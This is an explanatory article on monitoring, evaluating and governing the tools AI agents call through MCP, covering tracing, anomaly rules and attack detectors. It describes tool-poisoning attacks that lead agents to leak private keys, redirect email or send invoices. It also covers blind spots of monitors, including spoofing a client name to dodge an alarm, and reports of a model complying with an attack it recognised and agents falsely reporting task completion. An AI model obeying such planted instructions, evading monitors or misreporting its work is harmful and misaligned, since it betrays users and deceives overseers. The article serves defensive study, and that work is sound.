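# Monitoring, testing and governing the tools that AI agents use

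## How agents call tools, and where monitoring, testing and policy come in

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing one action after another. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to read a calendar, query a database or send an email. A tool is a function, service or program that the agent can call to read data or act outside the model. The people who run an agent often did not write its tools, and many have never read the code. Three kinds of supporting software have emerged in response. Monitoring records what agents do with tools, evaluation tests the tools, and governance enforces an organisation's rules on who may call which tools.

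Most of this software now centres on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024. Agents use MCP to discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. Monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries have risen from roughly 90 million to more than 700 million in a year, according to Anthropic figures in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. Automated builds inflate these counts, but actual use has climbed too. ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol.

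The number of MCP servers is harder to determine. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) gives 78,140 listings on 5 December, nearly all from the official MCP registry, but that total may include several versions of one server. Install counts exist for only 24,806 of the listings, and ten of those account for about 65% of all measured installs. Versions of the protocol are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol's site, and the maintainers announced on its blog that they aim to release the next on 30 March 2027.

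### One tool call, step by step

Three pieces of software take part in a call. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. Inside it, a client maintains the connection to one server, which offers the tools. As an example, suppose an assistant has the weather tool from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, and a user in San Francisco asks whether to take a coat.

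1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. A definition contains a name (`weather_current`), a description in ordinary language and a parameter schema, which sets out what the tool needs to be told: in this case a location and a choice of units.
2. The host merges the definitions from all its servers into one list and puts them in the model's context, the body of text from which the model works. The model matches the user's request against the descriptions, picks a tool and writes out the arguments.
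3. The client packs the tool's name and the arguments into a `tools/call` request and sends it to the server.
4. The server runs its code. The agent has no view of this step.
5. The server sends back a response (68°F, partly cloudy), which the host adds to the model's context. The model then answers the user or chooses another call.

The model never contacts the server directly, so other software can inspect, record or stop a call between steps 2 and 4. The current revision makes this easier for remote servers by repeating each request's method and tool name in its HTTP headers, the labelled fields sent before the message body. A program between client and server can then route and authorise calls using the headers alone, according to the release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The arguments mostly stay in the body, so a check on the headers alone will usually miss them.

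### What can go wrong

Tools can fail in ordinary ways, by being down, slow or wrong. The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), separates protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a booking tool receiving a departure date in the past. A tool execution error comes back as a normal response with an error flag, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. But an agent that keeps retrying calls to a failing server can bring down the services behind it, as Microsoft notes in a post for developers, and the protocol has no circuit breaker to cut off calls after repeated failures. A wrong answer with no error flag is worse in one respect, because nothing in the exchange marks it as wrong.

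The definition may also mislead the model by accident. If the weather tool's description listed forecasts but its code returned only current conditions, the model would pick the tool for forecasts it cannot provide. Names can be ambiguous too, because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification leaves clients to tell them apart.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model inside a tool's definition. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer built a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys first, pass them along in an extra parameter called `sidenote`, and not mention doing so. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the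 full arguments, so the user could not see the key. In a second experiment, the same tool carried instructions about a different, trusted tool for sending email, and the agent redirected all the user's messages to the attacker. The attack therefore works even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often these attacks succeed. Shaikh and Montaruli connected agents to a legitimate server and a malicious one, planted a secret in a shared folder and set the agents harmless tasks. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in twelve set-ups, eleven using agent frameworks (the libraries with which developers build agents) and one connecting directly to a model. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro,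 while nine of the twelve set-ups fell within three percentage points of one another. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions, so the resistance came mostly from the models.

In most of the successful attacks, the agent issued a call that served the attacker, but the secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of them. Many of the calls went to dummy tools that could not transmit anything, so that figure understates what the attacks would have achieved with working tools. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as an attack and then made the call anyway, which matters for anyone who plans to monitor agents by reading what they write.

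Shaikh and Montaruli identify three places where an attacker's text enters the model's context unchecked: the tool's description, the descriptions of its parameters, and the response. A poisoned response works much like a poisoned definition but takes effect later. A legitimate tool may fetch a web page or support ticket containing a stranger's instructions, which can steer the agent's next call.

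A server can also change after someone has approved it. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario where a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that validates suppliers' bank details. Later, a developer at the service alters the tool's description but leaves its name and visible summary unchanged. The new description asks for a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with each request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent attaches the invoices and the service returns a plausible answer. No single action looks wrong, because the tool was approved and the analyst was allowed to read the invoices. Here, "silent drift" means a change in what a tool or server offers while its name and identifiers stay the same, whether or not anyone intends harm. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists the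 same weakness among the problems it has observed: an approved server can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without triggering any review.

The last kind of failure can occur even when the tool has no fault. An accounts agent with an accurately described email tool may send the customer list to an outside address because that seemed the quickest way to finish the job. The owner forbids this, but Microsoft observes that the protocol has no step that checks the owner's rules before a call runs. The specification only advises developers to ensure that a human can always refuse a call. Dhamsania (2026) recounts in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the protocol launched with no rules on authorisation, and that these have grown stricter with each revision. They mostly cover how a client proves that it may connect to a server, not whether a particular email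 should be sent.

Checking tools one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files, another that fetches web pages and a third that sends messages. Each is fairly harmless alone, but together they let a stranger's web page contain instructions that can lead the agent to send out the private files. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) treats risk as a property of the whole session because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

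### Three questions, three kinds of tooling

The failures above need different remedies at different times, and it helps to sort the remedies by the question each is used to answer.

| Kind | Question | When it acts | Typical software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What happened? | During and after calls | Call logs, anomaly detectors | Often too late to prevent the harm |
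| Evaluation | Is this tool sound? | Before admission, and again at intervals | Scanners, test suites | Misses changes between tests |
| Governance | Is this call allowed? | At the moment of the call | Gateways, policy engines | Only as good as the rules |

Evaluation usually starts at a registry, a catalogue where people find and install tools. Registries list MCP servers, and some also list skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task and which tools to use. A scanner checks a tool or skill for signs of malice or weakness, usually before anyone uses it. Its findings inform vetting, the decision whether to allow a tool at all. Vetting happens before there is a particular task, so whoever decides doesn't know what the agent will later use the tool for. Testing also covers matters other than security, such as whether the tool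 returns correct results and how long it takes.

Runtime authorisation is the decision, made at the time of a tool call, whether to allow it. The decision depends on a policy, a machine-readable rule that states which agents or people may call which tools and under what conditions. For example, a policy might let the accounts agent send email within the company but require a manager's approval for email going outside it. Many organisations enforce these rules at a gateway, a shared proxy between agents and tools that can check, log or refuse every call passing through it. Snap and Uber both run one.

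Vendors sell both scanners and gateways as MCP security, which can cause confusion. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateway vs MCP scanner* (2026) lists 18 such products: 13 gateways, four scanners and one that does both jobs. A scanner cannot stop a tool call because it sits outside the call's path. A gateway can, but it is also one more program to keep secure, and the same index records a serious flaw in several versions of Docker's gateway.

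A single product can combine kinds that the table separates. A gateway that refuses calls normally logs them too, and some gateways also scan definitions as they pass through. The three kinds still address different questions, and answering one does not answer the others. In the invoice scenario, a scan on the day of approval would have found nothing because the description was harmless then. A second scan after the update might have caught the hidden request, but someone would have had to schedule it. A runtime rule that checked only the tool's name would have allowed the call, whereas a rule that inspected the arguments could have found thirty invoices where bank details belonged. Records of the calls would have helped investigators afterwards, and a program that compared the arguments with those of earlier weeks could have raised an alarm sooner.

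Microsoft recommends measures at each of these points, including reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's owner gives it. The NSA also recommends measures at several points: logging every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, scanning networks for unauthorised servers, filtering what tools return, and keeping an inventory of every tool in use.

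### How to read a detector's score

Scanners and anomaly detectors can miss real problems and flag harmless cases. Three figures describe these errors. Recall is the share of real problems that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions. It caught 20 of the attacks and wrongly flagged nine of the harmless descriptions.

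- Recall: 20 of 45, or 44%.
- False positive rate: 9 of 125, or 7.2%.
- Precision: 20 of the 29 alarms, or 69%.

Recall here depends on the mix of attacks, and only 26 of the 45 scenarios target the description field. Precision depends on how common real attacks are among the items scanned. In this test, more than a quarter of the cases were attacks. If a registry held 10,000 tools and ten were poisoned, a scanner with the same recall and false positive rate would catch four or five of the ten and flag about 719 harmless tools. Precision would fall from 69% to about 0.6%, and a reviewer would have to work through about 160 alarms for each poisoned tool found.

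## OpenTelemetry's standard record of a tool call

An anomaly detector for tool calls needs a record of those calls. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for telemetry (the data programs emit about their own running) and libraries that produce it. Its *Semantic Conventions*, a set of naming rules, define the keys and values that describe operations found in many applications. If every agent and server writes a tool's name under the key `gen_ai.tool.name`, one query can find all of last week's failed calls to the email tool, without anyone first having to translate between keys such as `tool` and `function_name`.

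### Spans, attributes and metrics

A span is the timed record of one operation, and a trace is the linked set of spans for one task. Each span contains its own identifier, its trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span of the operation that started it. The spans of a task therefore form a tree. Five types of span matter most for tool calls.

| Span | Usual name | What it times |
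|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | The agent's run on a task |
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | One request to the language model |
| Tool execution | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | One use of a tool, of whatever type |
| MCP client | `tools/call` and the tool's name | An MCP request, from sending to response |
| MCP server | `tools/call` and the tool's name | The same request, from arrival to reply |

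When a tool execution span and an MCP client span would describe the same event, the conventions advise adding the MCP details to the existing span so that the call isn't counted twice.

A span's details are recorded in attributes, which are labelled values. For an MCP call, they include the tool's name and the method, normally `tools/call`. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* adds the protocol version and a session identifier. Spans for the agent can carry its name, version and conversation identifier, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Each attribute has a requirement level. Some are always required, some are required only under a condition, such as `error.type` when a call fails, and others are opt-in, so a library omits them unless someone turns them on.

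OpenTelemetry also defines metrics, which are figures aggregated over many operations. *McpIncubatingMetrics* lists four for MCP: request duration and session duration, each measured by both the client and the server. The difference between the two request durations is roughly the time the message spent on the network, so it helps to tell a slow tool from a slow connection.

### How a trace crosses from client to server

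To attach its span to the right parent, the server needs the identifiers of the trace and of the client's span. The client puts both into `_meta`, a field of the message that MCP reserves for information about the exchange itself. Suppose an accounts agent asks a tool to check a supplier's bank details:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_bank_details",
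    "arguments": { "supplier": "S-2041" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e4b90d2a85f3364be09a7c5d81f26-5a0f93c7e1b2d468-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value of `traceparent` has four parts. The first, `00`, is the version of the format, the long string identifies the trace, the shorter one identifies the client's span, and the final `01` means the client is keeping this trace. The server opens its own span with the same trace identifier and names the client's span as its parent. It can then pass the trace on to any database or service it calls. The whole chain can appear as a single tree, according to the release candidate announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

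Ordinary web services pass the same value in an HTTP header. MCP cannot rely on headers, because many servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output instead of HTTP. The `_meta` field is part of the message, so it travels over either kind of connection, as the monitoring company OpenObserve points out. A header still works for remote servers, and *0033 Observability*, a Kube Agentic Networking proposal for agents on the Kubernetes platform, puts `traceparent` there.

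Several libraries used `_meta` in this way before the protocol mentioned it. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) proposed adding the key names to the specification, whose general rule is that such keys should have a prefix. If one library had followed that rule and written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, every trace would have broken at that library. The specification now makes an exception for `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Baggage can hold any values a developer wants to pass along the chain, so a company that puts customer numbers there may be sending them to every outside server its agents use.

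A joined trace also needs both sides to send their spans to the same store. A company can arrange this for its own servers, but an outside provider will not normally share its spans. The agent's owner then sees the request and its duration, but not what happened inside the server.

### Why a failed tool can look like a success

If the bank-details tool receives a supplier number that does not exist, the result is a tool execution error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that this error is returned as a successful result in JSON-RPC, MCP's message format, with the field `isError` set to true. A monitor that watches only HTTP status codes or JSON-RPC errors will therefore count the call as a success.

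OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions deal with this by having the library set `error.type` to `tool_error` whenever `isError` is true. Libraries do not always do so. In the bug report *OTEL*, the developer strawgate compared the conventions with raw spans from FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers and clients, and found that FastMCP never set `error.type`. Its client also closed the span before reading the result, so a failed tool left a client span with no sign of failure. On the server's span, FastMCP recorded the same exception twice. A dashboard built on the client spans would have shown no tool errors, while one that counted exceptions on the server would have shown double the true number. Teams that plan to rely on an error rate should therefore make a tool fail on purpose and check whether the rate changes.

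### From three calls to a rate, an error rate and a latency distribution

Suppose a user asks the accounts agent whether an invoice is safe to pay. It looks up the invoice on the company's own server, then calls an outside service to check the bank details, which takes two attempts. The durations are invented.

```
invoke_agent accounts                      8.2 s
├─ chat                                    1.9 s
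├─ tools/call find_invoice                 0.3 s
│  └─ tools/call find_invoice (server)     0.2 s
├─ chat                                    1.6 s
├─ tools/call check_bank_details           2.0 s   error.type: tool_error
├─ chat                                    1.1 s
├─ tools/call check_bank_details           0.6 s
└─ chat                                    0.7 s
```

The three tool calls took 2.9 of the 8.2 seconds, and the model took the rest. The failed check was the slowest of the three. Only `find_invoice` has a server span, because the outside service keeps its own records. An engineer can work out from the trace that the agent tried again after the model saw the error, but not how the arguments changed.

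To measure a tool's performance, a monitoring system collects the tool's client spans from many such traces. If agents called `check_bank_details` 1,200 times in an hour and 60 of the spans have an `error.type`, the call rate is 20 a minute and the error rate is 5%. The system also counts how many calls fall into each range of durations.

| Duration | Calls | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 s | 300 | 300 |
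| 0.25 to 0.5 s | 420 | 720 |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 300 | 1,020 |
| 1 to 2.5 s | 120 | 1,140 |
| Over 2.5 s | 60 | 1,200 |

The median, the duration that half the calls stay under, is between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, since the 600th of the 1,200 calls falls in that range. The 95th percentile is 2.5 seconds, because 1,140 calls, or 95% of the total, took that long or less. An average would not show the slow calls separately, but a user who waits three seconds for every twentieth check may notice them.

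These counts alone are enough to produce all three figures if each one includes the tool's name and the type of error. Grafana's *Observability (metrics and tracing)* says that the company's own MCP server publishes a table of durations labelled with the method, tool, error type, connection type and protocol version. The server publishes this table only when it runs over HTTP, so calls to a local copy aren't counted.

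Some newer features of MCP make it harder to measure call durations, failures and counts. Under an extension for long-running work, a server can answer `tools/call` with a reference to a task and finish the work later, while the client checks progress through separate requests. The span for the call then measures only how long the server took to accept the task, and doesn't record a failure ten minutes later. A server may also reply that it needs more information, such as a user's confirmation before it deletes files. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached, so one deletion can appear as two calls.

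### Simple rules for spotting anomalies

The easiest rule raises an alarm when an agent calls a tool it has never used before. The monitoring system keeps a list of agent-tool pairs and checks each new call against it. If an accounts agent that has only ever read invoices calls a tool that publishes web pages, somebody should probably look. The rule also raises an alarm whenever a developer gives an agent a legitimate new tool, and a newly deployed agent will trigger it all day. It cannot detect silent drift, because the attributes identify a tool only by its name. It also cannot run on Grafana's labels, which leave out the agent. It needs every span, but many busy systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and a single strange call could easily fall outside the sample.

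Another rule compares an agent's call rate with its usual spread. For each agent and tool, the system calculates the mean number of calls an hour and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the hourly counts typically lie from that mean. The score for a new hour is

score = (calls this hour − mean) / standard deviation

and an alarm sounds above a chosen threshold, often 3. If an agent makes 40 calls in an average hour with a standard deviation of 6, the threshold lies at 58 calls, and an hour with 70 calls scores 5. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 0.13% of harmless hours would score above 3. That sounds negligible, but a company that watches 200 pairs of agent and tool makes 4,800 such checks a day and would get about six false alarms from them. The real number would probably be higher, since agents tend to work in bursts. For tools that an agent uses once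 a month the rule is close to useless, because the standard deviation is so small that almost any use crosses the threshold. A high call rate is a good sign of an agent stuck in a loop. An attacker who needs only one call to take a file will not disturb it.

A refused call that the agent tries again deserves attention for a different reason, because the agent may be looking for a way around a restriction. Refusals can be hard to recognise, though. If a gateway rejects a call with its own error code, the span records that code. If the refusal comes back as an ordinary tool error, the span shows `tool_error`, as it would for a mistyped date, and the protocol's designers intended agents to retry after that kind of mistake. Clients can also repeat a call for innocent reasons. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that, under the current revision, a client that loses its connection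 while waiting for a reply must send the request again under a new identifier. A rule that flags retried refusals is much more useful when the gateway gives refusals an error value that nothing else uses.

### Why arguments and responses are missing

All three rules use metadata: which tool an agent called, when, for how long and with what outcome. The call's arguments and response are not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the messages to and from the model opt-in, and those messages contain the tool calls. Its example of a recorded conversation includes the argument "Paris" and the response "rainy, 57°F". Libraries follow this default. In the Python library for OpenAI's models, one line of code turns on the spans, but recording prompts and answers requires a separate setting, according to the database company Greptime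 (2026).

Privacy is one reason. An older version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, notes that users may type personal details they would not want sent to a telemetry store. A tool's response may also contain a payroll record or a customer's medical history. Engineers across a company can often read its telemetry, including many who have no access to the payroll database.

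The other reason is volume. An agent's host usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a system that records the full input each time stores the early messages repeatedly. If each of *n* steps adds *k* kilobytes, the recorded inputs total *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. Twenty steps of five kilobytes each contain 100 kilobytes of new text but take up 1,050 kilobytes in storage. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large.

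These savings make incidents harder to investigate. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, an outside service rewrites its tool's description to request thirty unpaid invoices. A default record would show a call to the usual tool at an ordinary time, with a quick reply and no error. It would not include the invoices or the new description. The investigator would have to hope that the agent's host had saved the conversation, or ask the service that took the data. Following the NSA's advice to log every call with its exact parameters therefore requires changing the default and protecting the logs as carefully as the databases behind the tools.

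One compromise, which OpenTelemetry allows libraries to offer, is to filter or shorten messages before storing them. A company could also add its own attribute for the size of the arguments. That size would have jumped in the invoice scenario, and recording it would not have exposed any invoices. The next section describes an experiment that measured how much a detector gains from seeing the content. Even a full record helps only if nobody has altered it, and the conventions don't include a tamper-evident log like the one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

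### An unfinished standard, and a protocol without sessions

The conventions for generative AI and MCP still have the status "Development", so names may change. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them from its main collection to their own repository, where it can version them separately. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The old pages remain online, but OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the conventions there, according to its notice *Moved*.

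Developers are already using the conventions before a stable version is released. Docker's software package *mcp* (2026) produces spans and metrics that follow the MCP conventions and passes the trace along in `_meta`. OpenTelemetry tells libraries that follow version 1.36 or older to keep their default output and produce the newer names only if the operator sets an option. Early adoption may therefore leave two agents in the same company recording the same kind of event under different names, and a query or alarm written for one can miss the other's events without warning.

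The current MCP revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year, and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records instead. But it also removes sessions, which OpenTelemetry's conventions relied on. Under the previous revision, a client connecting to a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client repeated in a header on every later request. A monitor on the server could group calls by that identifier. The new revision removes both the handshake and the identifier, and each request is now independent. For such requests, `mcp.session.id` has no protocol value to record, and the two metrics for session length have no session to measure. The revision also removes from MCP seven of the 25 methods in OpenTelemetry's older list, including `initialize` and `ping`.

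The trace identifier fills part of the gap, but it usually covers only one task and reaches the server only if the client sends it. The conversation identifier covers more, but it is recorded on the agent's spans and may never reach the server. Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A monitor could group calls by the handle, but arguments count as content, which the default record omits.

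Clients are supposed to send their name and version with each request, and a server could use these to tell agents' calls apart. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that senders report these details themselves and the protocol does not verify them, so developers should not base security decisions on them. If a server's new-tool rule identified agents by this name, an attacker could avoid the alarm by copying the name of an agent that had already used the tool.

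## An experiment in detecting attacks from tool-call traffic

A company that records only the metadata of its tool calls protects privacy and saves storage, but gives an attack detector much less information. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this loss. The study trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to tell attacked agent sessions from benign ones. A session is all the tool calls that an agent makes for one task. The classifiers had no access to the agent's reasoning or its model's internals, so a company could collect all the data they need at a gateway.

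### From a session to a graph

Zavrak turned each session into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), with one node for each tool call. Some edges join each call to the next. Others mark data flow, where text from one call's response seems to reappear in a later call's arguments. The program finds these by searching the later arguments for the first 50 characters of the response and for each of its first five words, skipping words of four characters or fewer.

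Suppose the accounts agent calls `find_invoice` and gets back text starting with "INV-8813 S-2041". It passes the supplier number S-2041 to `check_bank_details`, receives an error and tries again. The graph then has three nodes in a row, with data-flow edges from the first node to each of the other two.

Zavrak described the nodes in two alternative ways:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number calculated from a text. It normally changes when the text does, but it conveys nothing about the meaning.
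- **Content:** an embedding of the arguments and another of the response. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384 of them, that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model read only the first 512 characters of each text, so it would miss an instruction hidden further down a long web page.

This is a narrower kind of metadata than the OpenTelemetry record, as it leaves out durations and errors.

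Three of the classifiers, GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT, were graph neural networks, which adjust each node's numbers using its neighbours' numbers and then classify the whole session. The other five did not use the edges and worked from the average and maximum of each number across the session's calls. They were a small neural network, two simple linear methods, and XGBoost and random forest, which each combine the results of many decision trees.

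### The data and the score

Most of the results come from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 34 tools and 80 tasks, such as setting alarms, managing files and searching the web. Eight models carried out the tasks without being attacked, producing 605 benign sessions. All 3,797 attacked sessions came from one model, glm-4-flash. About 82% of the attacks altered both the arguments of a tool call and its response, 11% altered only the response, and 7% altered only the arguments.

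Because one model produced all the attacked sessions, a classifier might have learned to recognise that model's writing instead of the attacks. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model. The content might have, but there were too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to check. RAS-Eval has also changed since Zavrak's experiment. The latest version of its paper, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attack tasks, so new scores will not be comparable with Zavrak's.

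The other source was *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,000 simulated sessions with nearly 2,000 tools. People checked all the labels. Zavrak used 502 of the safe sessions and all 497 unsafe ones.

A classifier gives each session a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate attacked sessions from benign ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives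 1. AUROC does not depend on the share of attacks in the data.

### How much content adds

On RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The metadata result varied considerably across the three runs (standard deviation 0.106), but the gap between the two results is much larger. Zavrak's explanation is that the attacks mostly change the content of the arguments and responses, while the agent still calls much the same tools.

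The graph itself added little. All the classifiers in this table used content:

| Classifier | Uses the graph's edges | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Small neural network | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
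| GAT | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |

Logistic regression did as well as the best graph network, and the tree ensembles did clearly better. A team building such a detector can therefore probably skip the graph and focus on obtaining the content.

Detectors that use only metadata can probably score higher than 0.64. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on another benchmark, AgentDrift, and one that used no content reached 0.936. It used the order of the tools and figures such as the number of calls and the length of the responses. But AgentDrift's sessions are synthetic, and response length seems to have been a clue partly because of how the generating program wrote them, so the higher score may not hold up on real traffic.

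### When a classifier memorises the tasks

Researchers normally train a classifier on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If they divide the sessions at random, sessions from the same task end up in both parts, and the classifier can do well by memorizing what each task usually looks like. Suppose every undisturbed run of one alarm task gives a response of 48 characters. A classifier trained on a few of those runs could flag a 52-character response to the same task without having learned anything about attacks in general, and what it had learned would not help it on a new task.

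Zavrak measured the effect by testing GAT both ways. With metadata, GAT's AUROC was 0.640 when none of the test tasks appeared in the training data and 0.898 with a random split. With content, the increase was smaller, from 0.891 to 0.992. The figures in the table above come from the stricter test, on unseen tasks.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors did only slightly worse on new tasks in AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a domain share one set of tools. New tools were a much bigger problem. When they hid every tool's name from the detector that had reached an AUROC of 0.936, its AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Part of the cause was that the detector's training had included no unknown tools. Hiding some of the names at random during training recovered much of the lost performance. A company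 whose agents keep gaining new tools should ask whether a detector was tested on tools that were absent from its training data.

### What the detector misses

Recall depended heavily on what the attacker changed. In one test run with GraphSAGE and content, Zavrak found these results:

| What the attack altered | Sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and response | 527 | 86.9% |
| Response only | 77 | 81.8% |
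| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The bottom row is based on only 57 sessions, of which the classifier caught 21, so the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower. Detection drops because the embedding of the arguments barely changes when an attacker replaces one file path or recipient's address with another. An accounts agent that pays the right amount to the wrong account would produce this kind of session. Zavrak gives no such breakdown for XGBoost, which may do better.

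Results on ATBench were much weaker. GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.762, with 64.3% recall and a false positive rate of 26.4%, and the best of the other classifiers, random forest, reached only 0.784. The sessions are short, with a median of two or three tool calls, and the attacks are subtler. ATBench is hard for large language models too. Li and colleagues tested several on judging whole sessions. GPT-5.4, which had the best balance of precision and recall, caught 87.1% of the unsafe sessions, but almost a third of its alarms were false. Newer models may do better.

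XGBoost's AUROC rose to 0.986 when Zavrak pooled both benchmarks with 832 benign sessions from a third source. That source contributed no attacks, so a classifier could score higher just by recognising where a session came from. Zavrak therefore does not treat the score as evidence that pooling improves detection.

### Nine true alarms among seven thousand

XGBoost's precision, like that of the scanner for tool descriptions, depends on how rare attacks are, so its 92.7% recall and 7.1% false positive rate are not enough to judge whether it is good enough to use. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and attackers interfere with ten of them.

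- True alarms: 10 × 0.927, or about 9.
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.071, or about 7,100.
- Precision: 9 in roughly 7,100, or 0.13%.

If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, the month's alarms would take nearly 600 hours. In general, when a share *p* of sessions contain an attack,

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

In RAS-Eval *p* is 86%, and the same formula gives a precision of about 99%.

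For half of the company's alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one benign session in 10,800, whereas XGBoost flags one in 14. RAS-Eval is too small to confirm so low a rate, because a fifth of its 605 benign sessions is about 120, and one false alarm among 120 is already 0.8%.

Axelsson described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a hypothetical small computer network with two break-ins a day among 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Based on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

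Researchers studying agents have mostly avoided the issue. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors, including Zavrak's, and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None of the eleven varied that share. In Abbasi and colleagues' own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about twelve false alarms for each true alarm. Precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless sessions had been routine and 3.9% if they had all been unusual but legitimate.

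### What such a detector is good for

Zavrak's detector cannot be used for automatic blocking as it stands, because it needs the complete session before it can give a score, and by then the agent may have sent the email. Even if it could give a score sooner, it would interrupt about one harmless session in 14.

It could help an auditor choose which sessions to read first, but only to a limited extent. An AUROC of 0.975 means that, on average, 2.5% of benign sessions score higher than an attacked one. In a month of 100,000 sessions, that is about 2,500 benign sessions ranked above the attack, although the most blatant attacks should rank much higher.

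Narrowing the search first makes a bigger difference. A company could apply the detector only to sessions that a simple rule has already flagged, such as those in which an agent uses a tool for the first time. If one in a hundred of those sessions contained an attack, XGBoost's precision would rise from 0.13% to about 12%, meaning that about one alarm in nine would be real. However, the detector would miss any attack in a session that no rule had flagged.

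Results from a similar detector for a different problem support this more modest role. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a lightweight text classifier on cases where an agent wrongly reported that it had finished a task. When the classifier flagged a tenth of all sessions, it caught 72% of these cases, but half of its flags were false. A person still had to check its results, even though false reports of success are much more common than attacks.

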